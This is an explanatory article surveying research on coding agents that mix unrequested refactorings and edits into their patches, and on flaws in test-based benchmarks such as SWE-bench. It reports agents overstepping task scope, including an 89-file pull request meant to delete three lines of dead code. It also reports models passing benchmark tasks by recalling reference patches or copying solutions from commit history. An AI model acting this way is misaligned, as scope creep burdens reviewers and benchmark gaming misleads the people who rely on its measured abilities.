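|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | Keep | Fix |
| **Unnecessary** | Remove | Remove |

In the second step, the model rewrites the patch accordingly. If it decided to keep every refactoring, RefUntangle leaves the patch as it was.

The paper's example is an issue in Gson, a library that converts Java objects to and from JSON. Gson ignored its `nullSafe` setting, which controls how it treats null values, for some kinds of converter. SWE-agent with GPT-4o wrote a correct fix, which passed the setting to the class responsible. But it also overwrote the top of that class's file with code from an unrelated test, so the patch didn't compile.

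RefactoringMiner detected two refactorings, Add Parameter for the new setting and Move Class for the misplaced test code. RefUntangle classified Move Class as unnecessary and unsafe, so it removed the test code and restored the top of the file. It classified Add Parameter as necessary but unsafe because of the damage to the file. After the file was restored, the parameter needed no further changes. The new patch compiled and passed all the tests.

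This shows that RefUntangle can recover a good fix, but the "refactoring" it removed was an editing mistake, not a drive-by improvement to the code.

Tian and colleagues ran the tool with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the agent patches that contained refactoring. The models classified the refactorings as follows.

| Classification | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safe | 32% | 35% |
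| Necessary but unsafe | 22% | 7% |
| Unnecessary but safe | 12% | 17% |
| Unnecessary and unsafe | 34% | 41% |

Among the patches in which RefactoringMiner had found refactoring, DeepSeek classified 71% as containing at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, and Gemini classified 50%. These patches make up about 11–15% of all 3,691 patches, but the paper's introduction presents the 50–71% range as a share of "agent-generated patches".

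No human panel checked these classifications, and the two models differ by 21 percentage points on how many patches need changes. When a model can't find a listed refactoring in the patch, the instructions require it to classify the refactoring as unnecessary and unsafe, so some of RefactoringMiner's false alarms probably inflate the largest category. The researchers didn't run the same assessment on the human patches, so although humans refactored more often, it's unclear whether they also made more unnecessary refactorings.

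For the final test, the researchers took the patches that needed changes and left out those that had already solved their issue.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Patches rewritten | 476 | 370 |
| Compiled before | 94 (19.75%) | 70 (18.92%) |
| Compiled afterwards | 141 (29.62%) | 174 (47.03%) |
| Stopped compiling | 6 | 6 |
| Newly solved the issue | 6 (1.26%) | 16 (4.32%) |

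The paper's main result, a rise in the share of patches that compile from 19.34% to 38.33%, is an average over the two models. The starting rate is low partly because the experiment excluded successful patches. That exclusion also means the experiment can't measure how often RefUntangle would break a working patch. Users would need to know this, since they often can't tell in advance which patches are correct.

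The gain may also have little to do with refactoring. The second step tells the model to make sure the new patch compiles, and a capable model might repair many patches with that instruction alone. Tian and colleagues don't report how many patches a model repairs without the list of refactorings, so it's unclear how much the list contributes.

### Refactoring in agents' commits on GitHub

Benchmarks show what agents do on their own, whereas on GitHub a developer may have asked for a refactoring, edited the agent's work or rejected part of it before committing the rest. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses 14,998 Java commits from 12,256 pull requests made with coding agents. OpenAI Codex wrote 89% of the commits, so the results mostly describe that agent as it was in 2025.

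The researchers used RefactoringMiner to find refactorings and searched the commit messages for keywords to determine whether the refactoring was intentional.

| Commits | Number | Share of commits | Refactorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring found, keyword in the message | 3,907 | 26.1% | 32,611 |
| Refactoring found, no keyword | 1,882 | 12.5% | 18,801 |
| No refactoring found | 9,209 | 61.4% | 0 |

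By this classification, 36.6% of the refactorings are in commits with no stated refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues see this as a sign that agents often refactor as a side effect of other work. But only one in eight commits contains these refactorings, and those commits average ten each.

The keywords make it hard to tell how many commits are mixed. The list includes "Fix\*" and "Add\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Suppose an agent fixed the missing search result, renamed a variable on the way and wrote the message "Fix missing last result on each page". The commit counts as intentional refactoring because its message contains a keyword and its patch contains a refactoring, even though the message doesn't mention the rename. So the 12.5% probably leaves out many mixed commits, and the 26.1% that the paper describes as "explicitly targeting" refactoring is too high.

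In a later step of the study, Horikawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify the motive for each of the 3,907 supposedly intentional commits. It labeled 446 (11.4%) as bug fixes, which gives some idea of the error. The real number of mixed commits could be higher, because the model's only options were nine motives for refactoring and one for bug fixing. A commit that added a feature and tidied some code had no suitable category.

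Errors also occur in the other direction. A commit with no keyword in its message may contain only refactoring under a vague title, or the developer may have asked for the refactoring in an unrecorded prompt. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the developer or the agent initiated a refactoring, and they describe their subject as collaborative refactoring by humans and AI.

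An earlier version of the paper reported that 53.9% of refactorings were unannounced, and this figure still circulates. Both versions analyse the same number of commits and classify 3,907 of them as intentional, but the current version reports more than three times as many refactorings.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Refactorings in intentional commits | 7,127 | 32,611 |
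| Refactorings in other commits | 8,324 | 18,801 |
| Total | 15,451 | 51,412 |
| Share in other commits | 53.9% | 36.6% |

The share fell because the count grew much faster for intentional commits than for the others. Horikawa and colleagues don't explain the increase. Tian and colleagues cite the old total of 15,451 refactorings and describe them all as intentional, although more than half came from commits that were not classified as intentional in the earlier version.

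The revision also narrowed the gap between agents and humans in low-level refactoring, which changes only code inside methods. In the earlier version, 35.8% of agents' intentional refactorings were low-level, compared with 24.4% of refactorings in an older study of humans. The agents' share is now 27.6%. The most common refactorings in the current version are renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%).

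The researchers didn't count unannounced refactorings in similar human commits, so there is no human figure to compare with the 36.6%. They cite another study of agents' pull requests, in which agents refactored more often than humans (24.9% compared with 14.9%). This doesn't necessarily contradict the benchmark result, because developers on GitHub can ask an agent to refactor, while the benchmark's issues generally didn't include such requests.

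### The size and spread of agents' changes

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans and found that the human ones touched more files and changed more lines. If agents regularly made many unrelated edits, their pull requests might instead be larger or more scattered than human ones.

They measured the differences with Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of one human and one agent pull request, delta is the share in which the human one is larger minus the share in which the agent's is larger. A value of 0 means no difference. The last column below converts delta to the chance that a randomly chosen human pull request is larger than a randomly chosen agent one, counting a tie as half.

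| Measure | Cliff's delta | Chance that the human one is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines deleted | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines added | 0.28 | 64% |

Agents differed least from humans in the number of lines they added. They added somewhat less code than humans, but they deleted much less and changed fewer files. This fits the benchmark result that agents refactor less, since moving or restructuring code usually involves deleting some of it. The comparison of AgentPack with CommitPackFT suggested the opposite, but CommitPackFT excludes most large human commits.

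The agents weren't all alike. Copilot, Cursor and Devin made consistently small changes, while those by Claude Code and Codex varied more in size.

It's less clear whether agents or humans made more commits per pull request. Ogenrwot and Businge report their largest difference here, with a delta of 0.54, and write that human pull requests often have more commits. But their totals are 440,295 commits for agents and 23,242 for humans, or about 18 and 5 per pull request. Both could be true if a few agent pull requests contain a very large number of commits. Ogenrwot and Businge don't discuss the discrepancy.

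The agents and humans may also have done different work. Ogenrwot and Businge didn't match the two groups by project or type of task, and developers may give agents smaller jobs. An agent could make unnecessary changes in a small job and still produce a smaller pull request than a human doing a large job.

The study also measured how closely each pull request's description matched its code changes, using shared words and language models that compare meaning. Agents' descriptions matched slightly better than humans' did on every measure, which makes it less likely that agents routinely conceal large unrelated changes behind a narrow description. However, these measures compare the description with the whole patch, so failing to mention one renamed variable would hardly affect the score.

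## How reviewers respond to mixed changes

A reviewer who receives the search-results patch has one bug report and six hunks. They need to find the corrected `stop` line, the only one the bug report strictly requires, and then decide whether the other five hunks are safe. The `tmp` rename is quick to verify because the name appears on only two lines. The new check on `size` takes longer because the reviewer has to find out whether any page passes zero.

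A mixed patch also requires reviewers to switch between two kinds of checking from one hunk to the next. They check that a rename leaves the program's behaviour exactly as it was and that a fix changes it in the right way.

Merging a pull request brings in every change in it. A reviewer who wants a fix but not the rename submitted with it can accept both, reject both, or ask the author to remove the rename and then review the patch again.

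### Costs after the merge

Reverting a mixed commit also removes the fix, and it gets harder with time. Suppose the check on `size` turns out to crash a page, but a colleague has since edited the line that contains the new name `html`. Git can't restore the old version of that line without discarding the colleague's edit, so it reports a conflict that someone has to resolve by hand, even though the rename had nothing to do with the crash. Tian and colleagues cite a study in which refactoring was involved in 22% of merge conflicts, which arise when Git can't combine two sets of changes automatically. The conflicts that involved refactoring also tended to be more complex than others.

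Mixed commits also make `git bisect` less useful. The command can narrow 1,000 commits down to one in about ten tests, but it can't narrow the search within that commit. The programmer has found the cause if the commit contains only the corrected `stop` line, but still has six hunks to investigate if it contains the whole search-results patch. Splitting each of the 1,000 commits into six would raise the number of tests only to about 13, because each test halves the range.

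### Experiments on mixed and separate changes

Developers have told researchers that they find tangled changes hard to review and would like tools to split them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting improves a review. The study had 28 participants: 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They worked on JPacman, a version of an arcade game written in about 3,000 lines of Java. Each participant first added three small features to the program to get to know it.

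The participants then reviewed two changes totalling around 100 lines in seven files. One gave an enemy in the game new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring that moved a method's logic from the individual enemy classes to their shared parent class. The researchers had planted three bugs in the code. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request with a single commit, and the other half received a separate pull request for each change.

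| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found (out of 42) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |
| Median time to first bug | 5 min 4 s | 4 min 57 s | 0.79 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms has a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. The two groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, according to a questionnaire.

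The result for false alarms is weak evidence. It rests on seven comments, which the paper's first author classified. Di Biase and colleagues also ran six tests of this kind, including one on the time to the second bug. Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time even if splitting had no effect. A common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.008, but the researchers decided against any correction because they had run few tests.

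Screen recordings showed that reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code was used, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One false alarm in the other group came from a reviewer who thought that only one class used a method, when several did.

The experiment had only 14 people per group, too few to detect a modest difference, so its null results don't show that tangling is harmless. The patch was also small, and the participants were not the project's core developers. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for someone who reviews many changes a day. They count a higher number of suggested improvements among the benefits of splitting changes, although that difference was not statistically significant.

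In an earlier experiment, Tao and Kim gave students review tasks with and without untangled changes. According to di Biase and colleagues, the students did better with the untangled changes, in about the same time. The two studies differ on whether splitting changes makes reviewers more accurate, but neither found that it saves time.

The participants noticed the difference in structure. Those with one pull request were more likely to say that it covered too many features, and some asked in their comments for separate commits or pull requests.

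### Written rules and tidying in passing

Many projects require contributors to separate unrelated changes, regardless of what the experiments show. Under the Linux kernel's contributor guide, each patch should contain one logical change, and code should not be modified in the same patch that moves it to another file, so that reviewers can see the move and the modification separately. Google's guide for its own developers recommends keeping refactoring separate from features and bug fixes, but makes an exception for small cleanups.

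Goldberg and chanind defend tidying in passing mostly because a separate pull request takes effort. In an experiment by di Biase and colleagues, reviewing two pull requests took no longer than reviewing one, which partly answers this argument. But the experiment didn't measure the developer's work in preparing separate pull requests. The researchers expected this work to be minimal, though it may not be if the tasks are already mixed together.

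A compromise is to put the cleanup in its own commit within the same pull request, so the reviewer can read the commits one at a time. This doesn't help people who read the version history later if the project squashes each pull request into a single commit when merging.

The argument that tidying code while working on it saves effort is weaker for coding agents. A programmer who has the code open may have no other convenient time to tidy it, but an agent can easily return to the file later. Reviewers' time is just as limited when an agent writes the patch.

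### Two oversized pull requests

Tian and colleagues open with two pull requests, the first of which is from a project called balatro-rs. The issue was a request to remove three lines of dead code, meaning code that never runs. The agent's pull request changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. The developers compared its effect to a buffer overflow, a type of memory error that attackers can often exploit.

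In the second case, from celestia-core, an agent increased a timeout to fix a flaky test, one that sometimes failed for no good reason. The agent also added defensive code, which guards against errors that may never occur. A maintainer replied that test code didn't need this and asked the agent to "limit the changes to absolute minimum". The developers wanted the extra code removed before the pull request could go ahead.

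Tian and colleagues call both cases unintentional refactoring, but defensive code isn't strictly refactoring, since it changes what the program does when something goes wrong. They chose the two pull requests as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

The first patch was too large for anyone to review properly, but in less extreme cases size is a poor guide to how hard a patch is to review. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) points out that a long, explicit solution may be easier to understand than a short, complex one.

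The second case also shows why rejection rates can miss complaints about scope. If the agent removes the extra code and the maintainer then merges the fix, the record shows an accepted pull request with a revision.

### What changes before a merge

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such revisions in 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. They compared these with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

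The researchers also labelled a sample of the merged pull requests by purpose. Of those made with Claude Code, 39.9% had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. However, reviewers would want many of these mixtures. The three most common were a feature with tests, a refactoring with tests and a bug fix with tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) similarly found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were typically 2.33 times as long as developers', but that most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

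Of the 475 merged Claude Code pull requests, 261 (54.9%) had only one commit, which Watanabe and colleagues took to mean that nobody had revised them. The share for human pull requests was 58.5%, which was not significantly different. The other 214 Claude Code pull requests received more commits before the merge. The table shows the most common kinds of revision, and a pull request can appear in several rows.

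| Kind of revision | Pull requests | Share of the 214 revised | Share of all 475 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 102 | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Documentation | 62 | 29.0% | 13.1% |
| Refactoring | 58 | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| Code style | 50 | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 45 | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| Tests | 35 | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| New features | 33 | 15.4% | 6.9% |

In the examples of refactoring, which made up the 27.1%, people restructured the agent's own code rather than removing refactorings it had added. One reviewer found the same start-up logic in several places and moved it into a shared module. The style revisions included removing unused imports and correcting the order of others. The agent also did some of this work, since Claude co-authored commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests.

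Watanabe and colleagues had no category for commits that remove unrequested changes. They could have classified a commit like the one the celestia-core maintainer wanted as refactoring, style or housekeeping, so their study can't show how often reviewers reduce a patch to what the task required.

Revisions can also make a pull request more mixed. In one case, the agent added basic support for review comments, and a later commit extended it to multi-line comments. When a reviewer requests cleanup or an extra feature, the merged result may look tangled to an outsider even if the agent's first version did only what the task required.

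### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Reviewers seldom complain about scope when they reject a pull request. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Of these, 1,497 (46.41%) were closed without a merge. Two researchers read the discussions of a random sample of 306 and labelled the reason for each rejection. A third settled the 93 cases where they disagreed. The table combines their 14 reasons into broader groups.

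| Reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |
| Inactive, replaced by other work or no longer relevant | 76 | 24.8% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misdirected fix | 31 | 10.1% |
| Agent failure or usage limit | 26 | 8.5% |
| Failed automated checks or broke something | 22 | 7.2% |

None of the 14 reasons for rejection is excess scope. Finding no case among the 155 explained rejections would normally suggest a true rate below about 2%, but the researchers might have put fixes with unrelated edits under "incorrect fix" or "breaking change" instead of giving them their own label.

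The 46.41% is also a poor measure of reviewers' opinions. The most common reason was inactivity. In those 53 cases, the pull request closed automatically after a period without any response, so a reviewer may never have judged the code. The study left out Codex because the researchers couldn't reliably identify what it had contributed.

In Watanabe and colleagues' sample of 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, three (3.3%) were rejected as "too large", or about 9% of the 32 with a known reason. The maintainers closed one of these and asked for smaller, more focused pull requests. The most common known reason was that the team had chosen another solution (12.0%), and 59 of the 92 (64.1%) had no explanation.

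A large pull request can do only what someone requested, so these three may not all be cases of excess scope. A complaint about scope can also be counted under another category. One reviewer objected to a pull request because it was badly extracted, contained invented material and new styling changes, and broke the user interface. The study uses this as an example of a rejection for introducing bugs, but the reviewer may also have been objecting to changes outside the task.

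*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which Ehsani and colleagues found a similar ranking, with most rejections coming from abandonment, duplicate work and failing builds or tests. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged, which might reflect excess scope but could equally mean that larger tasks are harder.

The acceptance of a patch doesn't show that a reviewer approved of every line, or even noticed it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged performance fixes written by agents and found that nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never covered.

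### Reverted changes

Excess scope appears more often as a reason for reverting agents' changes. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, analysed 33,580 pull requests by five agents and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit that reverted earlier work, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. The researchers then labelled 500 of the reverting commits by cause.

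| Cause | Share of reverting commits |
|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and overengineering | 22.33% |
| Functional incorrectness | 22.13% |
| Code quality | 17.71% |
| Dependency management | 12.47% |

The first category combines side effects, which even a necessary fix can have, with overengineering, which means building more than the task needs. Even if every case were overengineering and the sample were typical, overengineering would account for reverts in only about 0.6% of agents' pull requests (22.33% of 2.66%).

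Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with scope and context rather than purely functional defects. The figures support this only weakly, because the top two categories differ by about one commit in the sample and both are well short of half.

The 2.66% may include commits that undid an earlier step in a pull request before it was merged, so it isn't necessarily a rate of reversal after merging. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared individual commits and found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of humans'. If agents' commits usually contained serious unwanted changes, they would be more likely to have a higher revert rate than humans' commits, although few people would revert a working fix to remove a rename.

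Developers can also keep the code and repair it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that agents' code disappeared from projects at about the same rate as humans' code but needed corrective maintenance at a 49% higher rate. The higher rate could reflect more bugs in the requested changes, in the unrequested ones, or in both.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass tests

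Most rejected pull requests on GitHub have no stated reason, so an experiment that requires reviewers to give one can provide better evidence. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that five language models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

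The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the best achievable score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

For each refusal, they chose one main reason:

- the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs
- it touched unrelated code and broke something
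- its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards

The second reason covers unrelated edits only if they cause damage. A maintainer who objected to a harmless rename would probably have chosen code quality, which also covers clumsy code in the fix itself. METR's results therefore show that maintainers refuse some patches that pass the tests, but not how many they refused because of scope.

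METR made the agents' patches look better than they would on GitHub by removing leftover debugging files before the review and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the task was also harder because the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments. An agent that added extra code, like the one at celestia-core, would have failed here even if it would have removed the code when asked. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

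The maintainers' standards varied too. They rejected about a third of the human patches, although they rated the average one 90% of the way to being ready to merge.

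## What test-based benchmarks miss

The maintainers in METR's experiment refused many patches that had passed the tests. SWE-bench and its successors score patches by tests alone, so most unrequested edits have no effect on the score. The tests can also fail a patch that does only what the issue asked, when the original pull request included other work and the benchmark's tests cover that work too.

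### Building and scoring a task

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task is based on a GitHub issue and the pull request that resolved it. The pull request contains tests and a solution, which becomes the reference patch. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the pull request, but not the solution or the tests.

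The benchmark uses two groups of tests:

- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the human solution is in place
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after

An agent's patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. The size of the patch and the number of files it changes don't matter.

This procedure sorts tests by their results, regardless of which part of the pull request makes them pass. If a pull request fixes a bug and adds a feature, the tests for both are fail-to-pass tests.

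### Which extra edits the tests catch

Suppose the search-results patch became a benchmark task, with the user's complaint about nine results as the issue. The new test, `test_first_page_is_full`, is a fail-to-pass test because the old code returns nine results. The project might also have an older test that checks that the home page lists five results. That test passes before the human patch because of the workaround in `home.py`, and it still passes afterward, so it is a pass-to-pass test. An agent that corrects only the `stop` line will fail this older test because the home page will then list six results.

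Suppose also that the home page and a monthly export script both call `count_pages`, and no test runs the script. The table shows what happens if an agent correctly changes the `stop` line and the home page, then makes one more edit.

| Extra edit | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renames `tmp` to `html` | Pass | The behaviour is the same |
| Reformats 50 other files | Pass | The behaviour is the same |
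| Renames `count_pages` but misses the call on the home page | Fail | The home page crashes in the older test |
| Renames `count_pages` but misses the call in the export script | Pass | The script crashes, but no test runs it |
| Adds an error for page sizes below 1 | Pass | A page that passes zero now crashes, but no test loads one |
| Renames `show_page` and updates every call in the project | Fail | The hidden test still calls `show_page` |

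More tests would catch the broken export script, but no test of the program's behaviour can catch the reformatting, because it doesn't change what the program does.

The last row shows that tests can also penalise a careful refactoring. The agent updated every call it could see, but it didn't have access to the test. Tian and colleagues allowed for this in RefUntangle, their tool for removing unnecessary refactorings, by telling the model to preserve the interfaces that tests use. They cite Kashiwa and colleagues, who found that renaming attributes or classes is very likely to break existing tests.

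### When the reference patch goes beyond the issue

The search-results patch also rejects page sizes below 1, which the user never asked for. If the programmer had written a test for this, it would have looked like this:

```
def test_zero_size_is_an_error():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        show_page([], 1, 0)
```

The test passes only if the call raises the error. The old code returns an empty page instead, so the test becomes another fail-to-pass test. An agent that fixes only the missing result will fail the task, even though it did everything the issue asked.

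A real example comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers x such that

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p).

`nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses the root 0. Zero is a root because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. A short check that returns 0 when p is prime and divides a can fix this.

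The original pull request resolved this issue and two others about the same function. Its description also mentions new support for composite moduli (non-prime values of p), which takes considerably more work. For example, the solutions of x² ≡ 4 (mod 15) below 15 are 2, 7, 8 and 13, and one way to find them is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, then combine the answers. An agent can't tell from a report about a missing zero that it should add this support.

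The benchmark's task description contains only the issue about zero, but its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Herzig and Zeller would have labelled a commit tangled if its message named several issue reports in this way. The SymPy developer may have seen the three issues as one job, since they concern the same function, but an agent that receives only one of them can't know that the other two belong with it. Putting the three fixes in separate commits wouldn't have helped, because SWE-bench builds each task from the whole pull request.

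SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, reduces this risk in two ways. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits rather than whole pull requests. Human experts then write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, to give the agent enough information to reproduce what the reference patch does. For the search-results task, the list could include raising a `ValueError` for sizes below 1. The test would then be fair, but the task would still have two purposes, and the agent would now be adding the check because the requirements include it.

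### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the screened tasks. The final benchmark has 500 tasks, including the SymPy task.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a second check, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

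| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation (narrow tests) | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functionality that the description doesn't mention (wide tests) | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and some of the unaudited tasks may be faulty too.

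The SymPy task is OpenAI's example of a wide test. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the other 25 wide tests came from pull requests with several purposes, so tangling could explain anywhere from one to all 26. Developers can also add an unstated requirement in a pull request with a single purpose. In a scikit-learn task from the original SWE-bench, the issue described a function that ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase out the setting, and the test checks for a warning with the exact wording they agreed on while discussing the pull request. The whole test concerns the reported problem, but an agent would have almost no chance of guessing that wording.

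Most of the faults were narrow tests, which often have nothing to do with tangling. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the programmer wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, as part of the solution. The test file imports it by name, so any solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. But tangling could cause some narrow tests. If a programmer renames a function while fixing a bug and uses the new name in the test, an agent that fixes only the bug will fail. The share of audited tasks with faults due to tangling could therefore be higher than 18.8%.

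### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The counts exclude any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

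OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that cover too little. The second type corresponds to the wide tests in the February audit, but many faults have other causes. In one task, the description specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two.

Unlike wide tests, tests that cover too little let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Scores also suggest that models can pass some broken tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

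OpenAI's general explanation covers more than tangling. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often with a long discussion in between, so the description, the code and the tests may not match. They also write tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. A pull request with several purposes can cause a mismatch between the description and the tests, but focused pull requests had the same problem in the scikit-learn and pylint tasks.

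In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For the SymPy task, the published requirements would include support for composite moduli, which is not mentioned in the issue. People comparing two agents could then check whether tasks like this one account for the difference in their scores.

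### Passing with knowledge of the original patch

A model can pass an unfair test if it learned during training what the human programmer did. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, depend on a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

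The same knowledge would also help a model pass when the reference patch is tangled. A model that remembers the SymPy pull request could add support for composite moduli, which the issue doesn't ask for, and pass, while a model that works only from the issue would fail.

Some models have copied a task's solution from the project's commit history, without having to remember it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June after some models did this.

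### Comparing patches with the reference

Since tests miss most extra edits, a benchmark could instead check how closely an agent's patch matches the human one. Tian and colleagues calculate two such measures. They use them only as control variables in their statistical analysis, not as scores, but the formulas show what could go wrong if a benchmark did score patches this way. The simpler one is file coverage:

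file coverage = |F_agent ∩ F_human| / |F_human|

F_agent is the set of files the agent changed, and F_human is the set of files the reference patch changed. The numerator is the number of files in both sets.

The search-results patch changes two files besides the test file, `pages.py` and `home.py`. An agent that changes only those two files gets 2/2, or 100%. If it also reformats 50 other files, it still gets 100%, because the formula doesn't count them. The agent in the balatro-rs case, which changed 89 files to remove three lines of dead code, could also have scored 100%.

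Line coverage is the share of the human patch's changed lines that the agent also changed, so it too ignores any extra lines the agent changed. For simplicity, the example counts only the lines of old code that each patch replaces. The human patch replaces six: one for the fix, one on the home page, two for the rename and two for the spacing.

| Agent's patch | File coverage | Line coverage | Tests |
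|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and home page | 100% | 2/6 = 33% | Pass |
| Fix, home page and 50 reformatted files | 100% | 2/6 = 33% | Pass |
| Rename and spacing only | 50% | 4/6 = 67% | Fail |
| Exact copy of the human patch | 100% | 100% | Pass |

Four of the six replaced lines in the reference are cleanup, so the patch that contains only cleanup gets twice the line coverage of the focused fix, even though it doesn't correct the bug.

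Dividing by the number of files the agent changed would reveal the reformatting, because the score would be two out of 52, or about 4%. But this measure also depends on the reference. An agent would lose no points for tidying an unrelated file that the human had also tidied, but it would lose points for updating a caller that the human had missed.

Removing the cleanup from each reference patch first would help, but someone would have to decide which lines are cleanup, and Herbold and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about that. Benchmarks with a known smallest fix avoid this problem.

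### Grading patches against a checklist

Another option is to grade the patch itself. Faros AI, which sells a tool for evaluating coding agents, has a language model grade each patch from 0 to 1 against a checklist for the task, without running the code. The company's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes a trial on about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Faros AI examined 152 patches that had failed the tests but got higher grades than the average passing patch.

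A language model classified 47% of these cases as near misses, such as a correct fix with a broken import, and 23% as valid solutions with a different design from the official one. In about a fifth of the cases, it found that the grader had overlooked a clear defect, such as unfinished code. These figures are weak evidence of how often the tests were wrong, because they rely on a language model's judgment and come from a company promoting its own product.

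A checklist can cover things that tests can't, including whether the patch stays within the task, but it needs an item that checks for unrelated changes. If it lists only what the task requires, an agent can reformat 50 unrelated files and still get full marks.

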